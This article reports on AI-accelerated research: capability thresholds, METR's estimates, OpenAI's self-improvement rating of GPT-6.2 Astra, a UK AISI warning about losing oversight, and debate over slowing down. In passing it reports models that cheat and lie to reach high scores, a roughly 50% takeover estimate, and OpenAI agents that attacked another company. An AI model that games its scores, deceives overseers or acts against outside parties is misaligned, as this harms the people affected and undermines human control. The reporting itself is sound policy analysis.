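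Some people in the industry question how much AI research has accelerated. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes two objections to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. One is that the finding lacks rigour, largely because Anthropic removed so much from the public version. The other is that Anthropic's progress seems to come from its rapidly growing spending on computing power. METR had access to Anthropic's compute figures, which weakens the objection about spending. The objection about rigour is harder to answer because outsiders can't inspect most of METR's evidence.

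### Thresholds for research ability

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for each. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place. The threshold for AI research can describe what a model is able to do or how much AI has sped up the company's research.

OpenAI's framework rates models on "AI Self-Improvement". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on the tests behind this rating. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, according to OpenAI's system card for those models.

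OpenAI used five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip that gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
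| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and predict held-back examples |

These tests, like others with a fixed goal, are weak evidence that a model can decide what to research. thezvi thinks they are good enough when OpenAI combines them with what its staff learn from using the model.

Astra is the first public model at this level, but OpenAI may have used another one internally earlier. A version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT, dated 23 November, also meets the threshold, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. OpenAI released both models despite the rating. When it released Astra, it also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of internal training and evaluation. thezvi credits the company for admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold, but doubts that these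 measures would be enough if they were needed.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold based on results, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is closer to the real concern, since a model could pass every test and still speed up research very little at a company with no spare chips. But it is much harder to measure, because the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a company near the threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the method it chose.

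METR thinks Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research but posed little risk of catastrophe. These views are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger. A few days before METR published its study of the acceleration, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional. Anthropic wrote that definition, holds most of the data and decides when to announce that the definition has been met.

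### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the most direct official warning about automated research so far. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They are "highly uncertain" but believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

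The letter is stronger evidence about safety techniques than about the speed of research. AISI has studied models and their safeguards for three years, but many of its figures on automation come from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia, the institute acknowledges that it relies on the companies' own assessments and doesn't know when AI development will speed up or by how much.

Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released the next day, gives four aims for the agreement:

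- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The G20 leaders don't meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. As of early December, the next step is a set of standards that AISI has promised to publish before the G20 meeting in Miami.

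### What companies could report

Inc. Russia says the standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring advanced models, managing risk and being open about automated research. Developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits.

OpenAI counts agent hours and Anthropic counts the share of work that Claude leads, so their figures don't show which company has automated more. A common standard would make the figures easier to compare. Each company could report how its newest internal model did on the same fixed set of research tasks, how much AI-written work a person had reviewed, and how long it had used the model before release. In its review of the February risk report, METR asked Anthropic for larger and more precise staff surveys and for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

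Anthropic's worry about helping other developers go faster is a good reason to keep some methods secret, but it is hardly a reason to withhold the percentage of code that a person has read. Companies could also give sensitive details to a body like AISI in confidence, though the public would then have to trust that body's judgment, as it now has to trust METR's.

### Whether to slow down

Some of the people calling for slower development work for the AI companies or help govern them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. HotNews.ro reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want their employers to stop training ever more intelligent models, while others expect to solve the technical problems eventually.

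Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects automated research to bring much faster progress within a year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that none of the proposed fixes can be relied on yet. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, rules and risk management they would need to stop later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is a personal judgment that no experiment can confirm, but the argument for preparing to stop holds even if the probability is much lower.

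Hyperdimensional also supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But the post treats losing that control as a fairly narrow risk, and warns that fear of it could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field. Such rules could block progress in areas like medicine, slow economic growth and weaken the United States against its rivals. The post compares this to the climate movement, which it says moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

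Both sides want people to stay in control, but they disagree mainly about when to act and how much to give up to keep that control. Waiting makes sense if companies and governments would notice in time that they were losing control, and could then stop. Waiting is riskier if the strongest models are in use for months before outsiders see them and other AI systems do much of the checking. OpenAI's pause in August is evidence that a company can stop some of its training, but it paused only after its agents had attacked another company. A slowdown by one company or country also has limited value if its competitors carry on, which is why Christiano wants governments to start on international coordination immediately, among other steps.
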